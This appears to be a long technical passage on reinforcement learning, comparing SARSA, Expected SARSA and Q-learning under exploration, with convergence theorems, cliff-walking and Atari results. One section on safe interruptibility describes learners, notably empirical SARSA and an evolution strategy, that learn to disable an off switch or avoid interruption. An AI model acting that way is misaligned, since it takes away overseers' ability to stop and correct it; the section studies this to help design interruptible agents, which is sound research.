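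SARSA and Expected SARSA converge to the same values, but at different speeds. SARSA's target for "edge" has a standard deviation of about 24. After 100 visits to the second state, the running average has a standard error of 2.4, which is large compared with the difference of 3.5 between 4.5 and 8. Once the agent prefers "on", about half of all runs have no "off" in the next 13 visits, and in those runs SARSA's targets match Q-learning's for all 13 visits. Expected SARSA needs only one sample of each outcome. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that its updates have no variance in a deterministic environment, so the step size can be 1. After one "on" and one "off", the next visit sets the value of "edge" to exactly 4.5.

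### Why exploration-sensitive values are well defined

In the safe-or-edge example, we can find the values by working backwards from the end of the episode. In an MDP that the agent can move through indefinitely, the definition is circular, because the values depend on how the agent will behave and an ε-greedy agent's behaviour depends on the values. There might be no set of values consistent with the behaviour it produces, or several, in which case the learner's limit could depend on where it started.

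Szepesvári and Littman developed the theory that settles the question in 1996, and Singh and colleagues, who include both of them, applied it to SARSA. They replace the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation with some other way of summarizing the values in the next state, written $\bigotimes$:

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \bigotimes_b \bar{Q}(s',b)$$

An MDP with such a summary is a generalized MDP. If the summary accounts for the agent's future exploration, it is an exploration-sensitive MDP. For an agent that takes its $i$th-ranked action with fixed probability $T(i)$, as in the restricted policies of the last section, the summary is

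$$\bigotimes_b Q(s,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} T(i) \times \big(i\text{th largest of the values } Q(s,\cdot)\big)$$

With ε-greedy probabilities, this is John's bracket.

The equation has exactly one solution if $\gamma < 1$ and the summary is a non-expansion, meaning that if every estimate changes by at most $d$, the summary also changes by at most $d$. Rank-based averaging has this property. If the $i$th largest estimate in a state is $x$, at least $i$ actions have estimates of $x$ or more. After the change, those actions still have estimates of at least $x-d$, so the new $i$th largest is at least $x-d$. The same argument in reverse shows that it is at most $x+d$. Each ranked value therefore changes by at most $d$, and so does an average of them with fixed weights.

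The learner's behaviour is less stable than this average. When two estimates cross, an action's probability can jump from 0.05 to 0.95, but the average value does not jump because the two estimates are equal at that moment.

Uniqueness now follows from discounting. Put two different sets of estimates into the right-hand side of the equation, and let $d$ be the largest difference between them. The summaries differ by at most $d$, so the results differ by at most $\gamma d$. Applying the equation again and again shrinks the difference towards zero. All starting points therefore lead to the same solution, $\bar{Q}$. (The safe-or-edge example has no discounting, but every episode ends within two steps, so its equation has a unique solution as well.)

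Singh and colleagues' Theorem 2 establishes that SARSA finds this solution. In a finite MDP, SARSA's estimates converge to $\bar{Q}$ with probability 1 when the agent chooses by rank with fixed probabilities. The theorem requires the program to store a separate estimate for each action in each state, the rewards to have finite variance, and the agent to keep trying everything. The last condition holds if every $T(i)$ is above zero and every state can be reached from every other. The step sizes for each state and action must also satisfy

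$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

The infinite sum lets the estimates move as far as they need to from a bad start, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of the noise die out. The running average, $\alpha = 1/n$, meets both conditions, while a constant step size fails the second. In the proof, if the largest current error is $d$, non-expansion keeps the average SARSA target within $\gamma d$ of $\bar{Q}$, so the updates move the estimates closer to $\bar{Q}$ on average.

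If exploration fades over time instead of staying at a fixed level, SARSA converges to $Q^*$.

### Why the limit is the best restricted policy

Theorem 2 shows what the estimates converge to, but not whether an exploring agent does well if it ranks actions by $\bar{Q}$. Theorem 3 proves that this ranking gives an optimal restricted policy.

In their proof, Singh and colleagues move exploration from the policy into the environment. They build an alternate MDP with the same states, in which the agent chooses a complete ranking of the original actions instead of a single action. The reward for a ranking is the average of the original rewards, weighted by the probabilities $T(i)$, and the transition probabilities are averaged in the same way. Every restricted policy in the original MDP corresponds to a deterministic policy in the alternate one with the same value. The alternate MDP is an ordinary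 MDP, so it has an optimal policy whose values satisfy a Bellman optimality equation. In each state, the best ranking gives the highest probability to the action with the highest value, the next highest to the second best, and so on. An agent that ranks actions by $\bar{Q}$ already does this, so its values satisfy the same equation. Since the equation has only one solution, the agent's policy is optimal among restricted policies.

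In the safe-or-edge example with ε = 0.1, the alternate MDP has two rankings in each state. Putting "on" first is worth 4.5 and putting "off" first is worth −94.5. At the start, putting "safe" first is worth 7.825 and putting "edge" first is worth 4.675. The last two values match the two agents' returns from before. An agent that takes the most valuable ranking in each state behaves optimally.

The convergence theorem requires only that the probabilities $T(i)$ be fixed and above zero. The optimality theorem also requires that they never increase from the best rank to the worst. If an agent gave its lowest-ranked action the highest probability, its estimates would still converge, but it would generally do better with the ranking reversed.

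The alternate MDP is useful only in the proof, because with ten actions it has more than three million rankings in each state. For ε-greedy-style exploration, Shani and colleagues use a smaller construction that keeps the original actions. In their surrogate MDP, choosing $a$ means taking $a$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise following a given exploration policy. That policy could be uniformly random, but it could also be a cautious hand-written controller. The best policy for the surrogate MDP would then be the best one to mix with that controller at rate $\alpha$.

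Their analysis also limits how far the restricted optimum can fall below the true one. Let $L$ be the most that an agent can lose on average, in any state, by letting the exploration policy choose once and then acting optimally. The loss in value from exploring at rate $\alpha$ for ever is at most

$$\frac{\alpha L}{1-\gamma}$$

if the agent has the exact exploration-sensitive values. The divisor allows for the same loss at every step. In the edge state, a uniformly random choice yields −45 on average instead of 10, so the loss there is 55. At the start it is 1. With at most two steps per episode, the same reasoning limits the total loss to 0.1 × (1 + 55) = 5.6, while the real loss is 10 − 7.825 = 2.175. The bound can therefore be loose, but it depends on the right thing. Constant exploration is cheap where a single random action is easy to recover from and expensive where it is not.

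Another method shares SARSA's target. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) describe agents that run whole episodes, average the total rewards that followed each action, and then make the policy ε-greedy with respect to those averages. If the averages are accurate, each round improves the policy until it is the best of all policies that give every action a probability of at least ε/m. An ε-greedy policy that ranks actions by $\bar{Q}$ is optimal among these policies.

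### Exploring without learning

Singh and colleagues raise an objection to their own theorem, which is that its learner keeps exploring but can no longer learn. This objection applies especially strongly to the safe-or-edge example.

Suppose a SARSA agent uses running averages, and after 100,000 episodes someone puts up a fence, so that "off" gives a reward of 0 instead of −100. At ε = 0.1 the second state is now worth 9.5, and "edge" is the better first action. But by then the agent has visited that state about 5,000 times and chosen "off" about 250 times. The estimate for "off" has to recover before the targets for "edge" can reflect the change, and the new targets for "edge" then have to outweigh thousands of old ones in the average. The agent needs about another million episodes before it prefers "edge", and it bears the full loss of reward from exploration throughout that time.

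A constant step size removes the delay but violates the conditions of Theorem 2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, SARSA's estimate for "edge" would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 5.5 even if nothing changed. This is more than the 3.5 that separates it from "safe" before the fence goes up, so the agent's preference would keep switching between the two. Expected SARSA largely avoids this problem because it averages over the agent's own choices, which are the only source of randomness in this example. With the same constant step size, its estimates settle, and it adopts the new route about 5,000 episodes after the change. With a step size of 1, it needs only one more "off", which takes about 400 episodes on average. If rewards or transitions were random, a constant step size would leave some noise in Expected SARSA's estimates too.

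### Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature

The proof of uniqueness relied on fixed weights, but under Boltzmann exploration the weights change with the value estimates. When the gap between two actions' estimated values widens, the agent also chooses the better one more often, so the average value can change by more than any of the estimates did.

If two actions have estimated values of 2 and 0 and the temperature is $\tau = 1$, the agent chooses the first action with probability 0.88, for an average value of 1.76. If the estimates change to 3 and −1, the probability rises to 0.98 and the average to 2.93. The average has increased by 1.17 although each estimate changed by only 1, so the Boltzmann average is not a non-expansion. With two actions, the average can change by at most about 1.2 times as much as the estimates, whatever the temperature, so discounting still guarantees a unique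 solution if $\gamma$ is below about 0.83. Many applications use discount factors well above that.

Singh and colleagues conjectured that their convergence result fails for Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature, because related algorithms were known to lack a unique limit. A one-state example shows how this can happen. The agent can "quit", which pays 0 and ends the episode, or "stay", which pays 0.2 and leaves it where it is. With $\gamma = 0.98$ the best policy is to stay for ever, for a value of 10. With Boltzmann exploration at $\tau = 1$, the value $x$ of staying must satisfy

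$$x = 0.2 + 0.98\; \frac{e^x}{e^x+1}\; x$$

This equation has three solutions, near 0.52, 2.99 and 9.98. At 0.52 the agent stays with probability 0.63. Because it can expect to quit soon, staying is worth little more than quitting, and so it quits often. At 9.98 staying is worth so much more than quitting that the agent almost never quits, which keeps the value of staying high. The solution at 2.99 is unstable because, on average, updates push lower estimates down towards 0.52 and higher ones up towards 9.98. An agent that starts with estimates of zero is therefore likely to end up with the poor solution. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has only one possible value for staying, 2.90, wherever it starts.

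Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe is the first published MDP in which Boltzmann exploration has two distinct solutions. The MDP has two states, one of them terminal, two actions and $\gamma = 0.98$. When they ran SARSA on it with a temperature of about 0.06 and a constant step size of 0.1, the estimates moved back and forth between the two solutions without settling. A constant step size leaves some noise under any exploration rule, so a failure to settle completely would prove little on its own. The existence of two solutions is stronger evidence. With shrinking steps the estimates might well settle, but which solution they reach could depend on chance.

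Such cases seem to be uncommon. Asadi and Littman also generated 200 random MDPs and tried to solve each by applying the modified Bellman equation repeatedly, with known rewards and transition probabilities. Under the Boltzmann average, the values had not settled after 1,000 rounds in 8 of the 200 MDPs, and 3 MDPs had more than one solution.

Their remedy is to change how the agent summarizes the next state's values. In place of the Boltzmann average they use an operator they call mellowmax:

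$$\text{mm}_\omega(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{\omega} \log\Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega x_i} \Big)$$

Like the Boltzmann average, mellowmax approaches the maximum as $\omega$ grows and the plain mean as $\omega$ approaches zero. But if one estimate rises slightly, mellowmax rises by a fraction of that amount, and the fractions for all the estimates add up to 1. It is therefore a non-expansion, and the modified Bellman equation has a unique solution. With mellowmax, the estimates settled in all 200 random MDPs, and each MDP had a single solution.

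Mellowmax gives only a value, but SARSA also needs probabilities for choosing actions. Asadi and Littman use the most random policy whose average value equals the mellowmax value. This is a Boltzmann policy with a different temperature in each state, and the program has to find each temperature numerically. SARSA with this policy converges to a unique solution. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) compares the alternatives and lists the extra computation as a disadvantage of mellowmax.

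A unique solution may not be a good one, and Asadi and Littman do not establish how far below the optimum it can fall. The stable values for "stay" in the stay-or-quit example are as follows.

| How the agent values the next state | Value of "stay" |
|---|---|
| Maximum (Q-learning) | 10 |
| ε-greedy average, ε = 0.1 | 2.90 |
| Boltzmann average, τ = 1 | 0.52 or 9.98 |
| Mellowmax, ω = 1 | 0.44 |
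| Mellowmax, ω = 10 | 6.60 |

At $\omega = 1$, mellowmax leaves only one solution, a poor one in which the agent stays with probability 0.55. At $\omega = 10$, the agent stays with probability about 0.99. Like a temperature, $\omega$ has to suit the scale of the rewards.

A convergence proof also doesn't show which rule will earn more reward in a limited time. Asadi and Littman tested SARSA on a simulated taxi that earns 1 for delivering one passenger, 3 for two and 15 for all three, with 25 runs of 300,000 steps for each setting. The ε-greedy agent, which Theorem 2 covers when its step sizes shrink, rarely delivered all three passengers. The Boltzmann agent earned significantly more, although the theorem does not cover it, and the mellowmax agent did at least as well as the Boltzmann agent.

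## What exploration-sensitive learning gains and costs

In the safe-or-edge example, SARSA earned more than Q-learning while the agent explored and less once exploration stopped. The size of both differences depends mainly on how much damage a single random action can do.

### Walking beside a cliff

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) compares the two rules on a task called cliff walking. The agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to a goal in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The course notebook *Mini Project* sets out the grid square by square. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and the episode continues until it reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted, and both agents are ε-greedy with ε = 0.1.

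The quickest route goes up one row, right along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, in 13 moves. Q-learning learns the values of this route. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. After the first episodes, SARSA collects more reward than Q-learning, although only Q-learning has found the optimal policy.

With four actions, the agent takes any particular wrong action with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, one wrong action takes the agent over the edge. The chance of making ten moves along these squares without falling is 0.975^10, or about 78%. Solving the value equations for three fixed routes shows how much reward the agent loses by falling.

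| Route | Return without exploration | Average return at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | about −50 |
| One row higher | −15 | about −21 |
| Top row | −17 | about −22 |

On the edge route, the agent falls about once in three episodes. One row higher, a fall usually requires two consecutive downward moves. The probability of this from any given square is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. Moving up a second row adds two more moves to the route and prevents few further falls, so the optimal restricted policy stays one row above the edge route.

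The detour is worthwhile even at much lower exploration rates. It costs two moves. A stray step down from the edge row costs about 105 more than one from the row above, and it can happen on ten squares, with probability ε/4 on each. The edge is the better route only if

$$10 \times \frac{\varepsilon}{4} \times 105 < 2$$

which means that ε must be below about 0.008. Sutton and Barto note that both rules would converge to the optimal policy if ε were gradually reduced. On this grid, SARSA would have good reason to keep its detour until fewer than one action in a hundred was exploratory.

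Expected SARSA is well suited to this task. When SARSA moves onto the edge row, its target depends on whether the next action is the fatal one, which gives the target a standard deviation of about 17. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate for such a move would fluctuate by about 4, more than the differences between the two safer routes. Expected SARSA avoids this noise, as it did in the safe-or-edge example. Van Seijen and colleagues formulate hypotheses about when Expected SARSA will outperform SARSA and Q-learning. Cliff walking favours Expected SARSA because exploration is dangerous, which hurts Q-learning, and because the agent's own choices are the only source of noise, which hurts SARSA.

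### Bias and sensitivity to error

The calculations so far assume accurate estimates. Shani and colleagues also bound the loss when the estimates are wrong. Suppose the agent's estimates of the exploration-sensitive state values are off by at most $\delta$. If it treats them as correct and explores at rate $\alpha$, its value falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{\alpha L}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2(1-\alpha)\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

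The first term, the bias, is the bound from the last section for an agent with exact values. $L$ is the largest value of $L(s)$, the average loss from a single exploratory choice in state $s$. In the safe-or-edge example, $L(s)$ is 1 at the start and 55 at the edge.

The second term, the sensitivity to error, shrinks as $\alpha$ grows because wrong estimates do less harm when the agent ignores them more often. But exploring more reduces the total bound only if $L < 2\gamma\delta$, meaning that the worst random action loses less than about twice the error in the estimates. With $L = 55$, the estimates would have to be off by more than 27. The bound therefore doesn't justify exploring more in dangerous places for robustness.

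It also does not show that exploration-sensitive values are easier to learn, because it assumes the same $\delta$ for every $\alpha$. Shani and colleagues leave that question open.

The bound is more useful for deciding where to explore. If the exploration rate varies by state, the bias depends on the largest product $\alpha(s)L(s)$. In the safe-or-edge example, the largest product is 5.5 when the rate is 0.1 everywhere, and it falls to 0.55 if the designer lowers the rate to 0.01 in the second state only. The second state is then worth 9.45 to the exploring agent, "edge" becomes the better first action, and the agent earns 9.38 per episode instead of 7.825. But the designer has to know in advance which states are dangerous to explore in.

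Shani and colleagues tested this idea on a cliff grid divided by a barrier with a narrow passage through it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, a fall ends the episode with a reward of −1, and a few squares on the near side give a tiny reward. The agent needs a high exploration rate, 0.3, because the passage is narrow. But at that rate, the best restricted policy is to stay on the near side and never go to the goal. Lowering the rate to 0.1 in and around the passage improved the results of the exploration-sensitive learners. It did not help Q-learning, whose target values do not depend on the exploration rate.

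### What happens when exploration is reduced

As the last section described, when an agent mixes a learned policy with a fixed exploration policy, reducing the share of exploration after learning never makes the learned policy worse than it was at the original rate. However, its value may not rise steadily as exploration decreases. In a counterexample by Shani and colleagues, a policy learned at an exploration rate of 0.25 is worth 0.7875γ at that rate, 0.81γ at a rate of 0.1, and 0.8γ with no exploration.

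The safe-or-edge example has the same property on a smaller scale. If the agent prefers "safe" and explores at rate ε in both states, it earns

$$8 + \varepsilon - 27.5\,\varepsilon^2$$

per episode. This is 7.825 at ε = 0.1, rises to about 8.009 near ε = 0.018, and is 8 at ε = 0. At low exploration rates, "edge" is the better first action, and the agent takes it only when it explores. An agent trained at a high exploration rate may therefore need further learning after the rate is reduced, because its preferences still reflect a danger that has mostly gone.

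Since even the basic guarantee fails under Gaussian noise, a designer who plans to remove such noise should test the policy without it.

### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

Shani and colleagues also tested whether exploration-sensitive learning helps when a neural network estimates the values. They adapted existing algorithms in two ways, which differ in the action the program records. Suppose the greedy choice is "on" but the agent explores and takes "off". The expected version records "off" and averages over exploration in the next state, as John's rule does. The surrogate version records "on" and treats the exploration as randomness in the environment.

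In the second state of the safe-or-edge example, with ε = 0.1, taking "on" is worth 10 and taking "off" is worth −100. Choosing "on" is worth only 4.5, because the agent might not carry out its choice, and choosing "off" is worth −94.5. The gap shrinks from 110 to 99, but "on" is still better. Shani and colleagues prove that the best actions are always the same under both kinds of values. They also prove that both versions converge when the values are stored in a table, provided the surrogate version updates every action in a state whenever the agent explores. They could not prove this for a simpler surrogate version that updates only the recorded action, since the agent may keep repeating its greedy choice and never update the others. They nevertheless used the simpler version for the Atari games.

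Shani and colleagues chose five Atari games in which a wrong action can end the episode suddenly. The baseline was Double DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning. All agents used ε = 0.01 in training and 0.001 in the test. For continuous actions, the baseline was DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. It controlled six simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 during training and none in the test. They averaged these results over ten runs and did not tune the settings for the new algorithms. The table gives the scores of the baselines and the surrogate versions.

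| Task | Baseline, training | Surrogate, training | Baseline, test | Surrogate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 350 ± 4 | 357 ± 4 | 402 ± 14 | 392 ± 5 |
| Fishing Derby | −45 ± 9 | −8 ± 8 | −37 ± 15 | −3 ± 19 |
| Frostbite | 1,191 ± 171 | 1,908 ± 162 | 1,720 ± 191 | 2,686 ± 278 |
| Qbert | 13,221 ± 565 | 14,240 ± 225 | 15,627 ± 497 | 16,082 ± 338 |
| Riverraid | 8,602 ± 205 | 11,476 ± 79 | 9,049 ± 443 | 12,846 ± 241 |
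| Ant | 809 ± 47 | 993 ± 110 | 1,611 ± 120 | 1,754 ± 184 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,255 ± 804 | 3,848 ± 248 | 2,729 ± 936 | 4,579 ± 298 |
| Hopper | 1,864 ± 139 | 2,566 ± 155 | 3,099 ± 113 | 3,037 ± 78 |
| Humanoid | 1,281 ± 142 | 1,703 ± 272 | 1,688 ± 223 | 2,154 ± 408 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 694 ± 109 | 998 ± 3 | 999 ± 2 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Walker | 1,722 ± 170 | 2,587 ± 214 | 3,031 ± 298 | 3,501 ± 240 |

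On the simulated bodies, the surrogate version scored higher in training on all six tasks, with no overlap between the ranges. In the test, which had no noise, the difference was this clear only on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the surrogate version scored 38% higher in training but no higher in the test. One would expect this if the main benefit is coping with noise while it is present.

The Atari results are harder to interpret. Test scores rose by 56% on Frostbite and 42% on Riverraid, but not on Breakout. The expected version did not clearly beat the baseline in testing on any of the five games, and in training on Frostbite it scored 794 against the baseline's 1,191. In theory, both versions aim for the same policy, so the difference between them must come from how the networks learn. So counting exploration cannot by itself explain the large gains. At ε = 0.01, Q-learning's targets differ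 little from exploration-sensitive ones unless a random action is disastrous. Shani and colleagues also warn that counting exploration can hurt performance in games that demand great accuracy.

### Whisky, gold and the off switch

The designer sets the exploration rate in all these tasks, but the agent can change it in the whisky and gold environment, one of the small test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent has to reach a gold coin, and a flask of whisky is on the way. Drinking the whisky gives a small reward but raises the exploration rate to 0.9, so most later actions are random. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

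At that rate, with four actions, the agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.325 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.225. Away from walls, it needs about ten moves to advance one square. If the whisky gives a reward of 5 and each move a reward of −1, the agent loses more than it gains by drinking, even with only one square left to go. Q-learning ignores this loss because its target for drinking is calculated as if every later action will be the best one. The best course after drinking is still to go straight to the gold, so the whisky appears to add 5 to the return. SARSA's targets include the wandering that follows, so SARSA learns to avoid the flask. It should do so even if the sober agent's exploration fades to zero, because the exploration that follows drinking does not fade.

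Here, counting future behaviour gives the result the designer wants, but human intervention can reverse this. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) imagine a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a higher reward, carry boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, someone has to shut it down and bring it in. A robot that counts these interruptions in its value estimates may learn to stay indoors, although its owner wants the outdoor work done. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead.

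Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. While it lasts, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still, with a probability $\theta$ that approaches 1 over time. They judge the learner by how well its own policy would do from the situations the interrupted agent reaches if nobody interrupted it again. If that policy becomes asymptotically optimal, the learner is safely interruptible.

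They prove that Q-learning can meet this standard and that SARSA cannot in general. Their counterexample has two states and $\gamma = 0.5$. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a second state, where the agent can get another 1, or 0 if someone interrupts it. Without interruptions, the second action is worth 2 and repeating the first is worth 1.8. If the probability of interruption is at least one half, the second action is worth less than 1.75, so SARSA settles on the first action and never enters the second state. Its value at every step is then 0.2 lower than it could be without interruptions, so it fails even the weak version of asymptotic optimality.

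Q-learning's target does not depend on the interruptions, but the agent must still try every action often enough. If a state's exploration rate on the $n$th visit is $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the probability of interruption is $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, the chance that the agent explores without being interrupted is $1/n$. The sum of these chances is infinite, so in a finite MDP where every state can be reached from every other, the agent tries every action infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong expect that leaving interrupted episodes out of the data would introduce a bias of its own.

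SARSA needs only a small change to become safely interruptible under the same conditions. The program draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one. The targets in this variant, Safe-SARSA, still reflect the agent's exploration but not the interruptions.

The variant also corrects the common explanation that SARSA and Q-learning differ because one learns on-policy and the other off-policy, which Langlois and Everitt (2021) attribute to *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, they point out that an on-policy learner can ignore changes to its actions if its targets use the policy it intended to follow. They call this learner virtual SARSA and the ordinary kind empirical SARSA. They tested both, along with Q-learning and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy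 with the highest total reward. They used a smaller whisky and gold grid and a grid on which a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses both worlds to test language-model agents, gives the chance of being stopped as 50% per episode. The table shows what Langlois and Everitt's learners preferred after 100 million steps.

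| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual SARSA | no | yes |
| Empirical SARSA | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

No learner behaved as intended in both worlds. Each one either accounted for changes to its actions or ignored them, whether the change came from whisky or from a supervisor. This pattern agrees with Langlois and Everitt's proofs. They had shrunk the original whisky grid from 6 by 3 squares to 4 by 2 and, because wandering does little harm in such a small space, biased the random actions away from the gold. On the off-switch grid, individual runs switched back and forth between strategies during training, and Langlois and Everitt think that a fixed learning rate made virtual SARSA's training unstable.

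Another weakness of empirical SARSA is that the equations for its values may have no solution when a supervisor's intervention can depend on the agent's whole policy. The existence and uniqueness result in the last section does not cover such cases because it assumes a fixed exploration rule.

A designer can still get the intended behaviour in both worlds by choosing which action to record. If the program records the action the agent chose before the whisky randomized it, the randomness becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. If the program records the action that an interruption forced, Q-learning ignores the interruption. The first method, which is the same as the surrogate version of Shani and colleagues, works only if the change to the action depends solely on the current state and the chosen action. It therefore can't handle a supervisor who inspects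 the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

### Will exploration continue in use?

An agent that will explore at a fixed rate throughout its use should learn exploration-sensitive values for that rate and way of exploring. Expected SARSA is the natural choice when the program can calculate the action probabilities, and SARSA is a noisier substitute when it can't. Q-learning's policy is better only where a random action does little harm or exploration is very rare, as on the cliff grid with ε below 0.008.

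If the agent trains in a simulator and the user then switches exploration off, Q-learning has the right target. Falls in the simulator do no harm, and an exploration-sensitive policy would keep taking a detour to avoid a danger that no longer exists. The results on HalfCheetah and Riverraid are a reason to try both kinds of value when using neural networks, and to compare the final policies with exploration off.

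When an agent trains in the real world, losses during and after training both count. On the cliff grid, once both agents have learned their routes, the edge route's return per episode is about 29 lower than the best detour's while ε is 0.1, and 2 higher once exploration has stopped. Choosing the edge from the start therefore gives more total reward only if the agent completes at least about fifteen episodes without exploration for every one with it.

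A program that keeps its values in tables can avoid this choice by maintaining two tables. It acts on the exploration-sensitive table during training, then switches to the Q-learning table when exploration ends. This works because Q-learning can learn from another policy's actions. However, the cautious agent will visit the edge less often, so the Q-learning table will take longer to become accurate there.

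If exploration fades gradually to zero, SARSA's values converge to Q-learning's, and the choice between the two affects only the losses during learning. On the cliff grid, those losses depend on how long ε stays above 0.008. If ε is $1/n$ in the $n$th episode, it falls below that level after about 130 episodes. If ε is $1/\sqrt{n}$, it takes about 17,000 episodes.

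## Setting the schedule: exploration that fades without stopping

An exploration rate can approach zero too fast. If ε falls as 1/n², where n counts the agent's visits to a state, the agent has an even chance of never exploring in that state again after its first visit. If ε falls as 1/n, the agent explores there infinitely often with probability 1. Both rates stay above zero and tend to zero, so a designer needs a more exact rule than "reduce exploration gradually".

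### The two conditions

Singh and colleagues require two things of a learning policy whose exploration fades:

1. In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the agent takes the action with the highest current estimate with probability 1.

A policy that meets both conditions is called GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The second condition requires only that the chance of an exploratory action at any given step tends to zero, so exploration need not end.

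*Worksheet #7* (2023), from the university course CMPUT 365, uses small counterexamples to show that SARSA needs exploration that both continues forever and fades. In one, a single state has an action that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the agent takes this action only once, its estimate stays at 0 or 1 forever, although the true value is 0.5. Q-learning would fail in the same way. A SARSA agent that follows a fixed random policy can learn only the values of that policy.

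Q-learning's estimates need only the first condition, but its behaviour needs both, as the lecture slides B(E)4M36SMU's *Reinforcement Learning 3* (2019) point out.

### The convergence theorem for SARSA

Theorem 1 of Singh and colleagues states that SARSA(0) with a GLIE learning policy succeeds on both counts. With probability 1, its estimates converge to $Q^*$ and the policy it follows converges to an optimal one. The theorem assumes that

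- the MDP is finite and "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other;
- the program stores a separate estimate for each action in each state;
- the step sizes for each state and action lie between 0 and 1, add up to infinity, and have squares with a finite sum;
- the rewards have finite variance.

SARSA converges under the same assumptions when exploration is constant, though to different values. Singh and colleagues believed that these were the first convergence results for any on-policy algorithm, but warned that the results, which cover only one-step updates, do not seem to extend naturally to multi-step methods. Chi (2023) states without proof in the lecture slides *Online RL* that agents that average the returns of whole episodes also converge under GLIE.

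Szepesvari (1998), in *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, drops the communicating assumption for Q-learning and shows that the estimates still converge to $Q^*$ in all the states that the agent visits infinitely often. These states form a smaller MDP that the agent cannot leave. The agent takes every action in them infinitely often, so if an action had some chance of leading to a state outside the set, the agent would visit that state infinitely often too, and it would belong to the set. The Bellman equation for these states is therefore the same as in the full MDP. An agent that can no longer return to some states still learns to act optimally in the states it keeps visiting, but its estimates for the states it left may stay wrong forever.

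### Why SARSA ends up where Q-learning does

The proof splits SARSA's target into Q-learning's target and an error term:

$$r + \gamma Q(s',a') = \Big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\Big] + C, \qquad C = \gamma\Big[Q(s',a') - \max_b Q(s',b)\Big]$$

The error $C$ is zero if the next action is greedy and cannot be positive otherwise. In the safe-or-edge example, it is −110 when the agent steps off after choosing "edge". That happens with probability ε/2, so $C$ averages −55ε. This average is −5.5 at ε = 0.1, which was enough to make SARSA prefer "safe", but only −0.055 at ε = 0.001.

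Now let $d$ be the largest error in the current estimates. The average Q-learning target is within $\gamma d$ of $Q^*$, so Q-learning's updates shrink the error. The average SARSA target is within $\gamma d + c$, where $c$ is the largest average size of $C$. The updates still shrink the error as long as $\gamma d + c$ is less than $d$, or in other words as long as

$$d > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimates could get stuck with errors of up to ten times $c$, but if $c$ tends to zero, so does this bound. Singh and colleagues turn the argument into a lemma that also covers random noise in rewards and transitions, which averages out under the step-size conditions.

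The proof must still show that $c$ tends to zero. The average size of $C$ is at most the chance of a non-greedy action times the spread between the estimates. The second GLIE condition makes that chance vanish, so it is enough to show that the spread stays bounded. To do this, the proof compares SARSA with two imaginary learners that start from the same estimates and update the same states and actions in the same order. One is ordinary Q-learning, and the other uses the minimum over next actions instead of the maximum. SARSA's estimates always lie between theirs, and both learners converge, so the spread stays bounded.

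Once the estimates are close enough to $Q^*$, the greedy actions are optimal, and the agent takes them with a probability that tends to 1. Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Model-Free RL*, puts a number on how close its behaviour then is. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no estimate is off by more than $\delta$, and no state has an exploration rate above ε, the agent's current policy falls short of the optimal value by at most

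$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$, values lie between −10 and 10. With the schedule ε = 1/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state $s$, the shortfall is at most 1 once the agent has visited every state 400 times and every estimate is within 0.025 of the truth. This bound holds for a policy that stays fixed from then on. The agent's policy keeps changing, but all the later policies are close to optimal too, so the gap $\Delta_t$ also goes to zero with probability 1. SARSA with a GLIE policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal.

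For Q-learning, the error term is zero from the start, and the rest of the argument still holds. Singh and colleagues note that the argument works for any update rule whose estimates stay bounded and converge to $Q^*$ when the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The designer can therefore choose the update rule and the schedule separately. In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) report that a Q-learning agent whose policy changes as it learns explores less well than one that follows a fixed exploratory policy, but its own policy converges to an optimal one.

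### How fast ε may fall

The theorem assumes infinite exploration, so the schedule has to provide it. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent takes an action in a state infinitely often with probability 1 if its chances of taking that action on the first visit, the second visit, and so on add up to infinity. If the sum is finite, the agent takes the action only finitely often.

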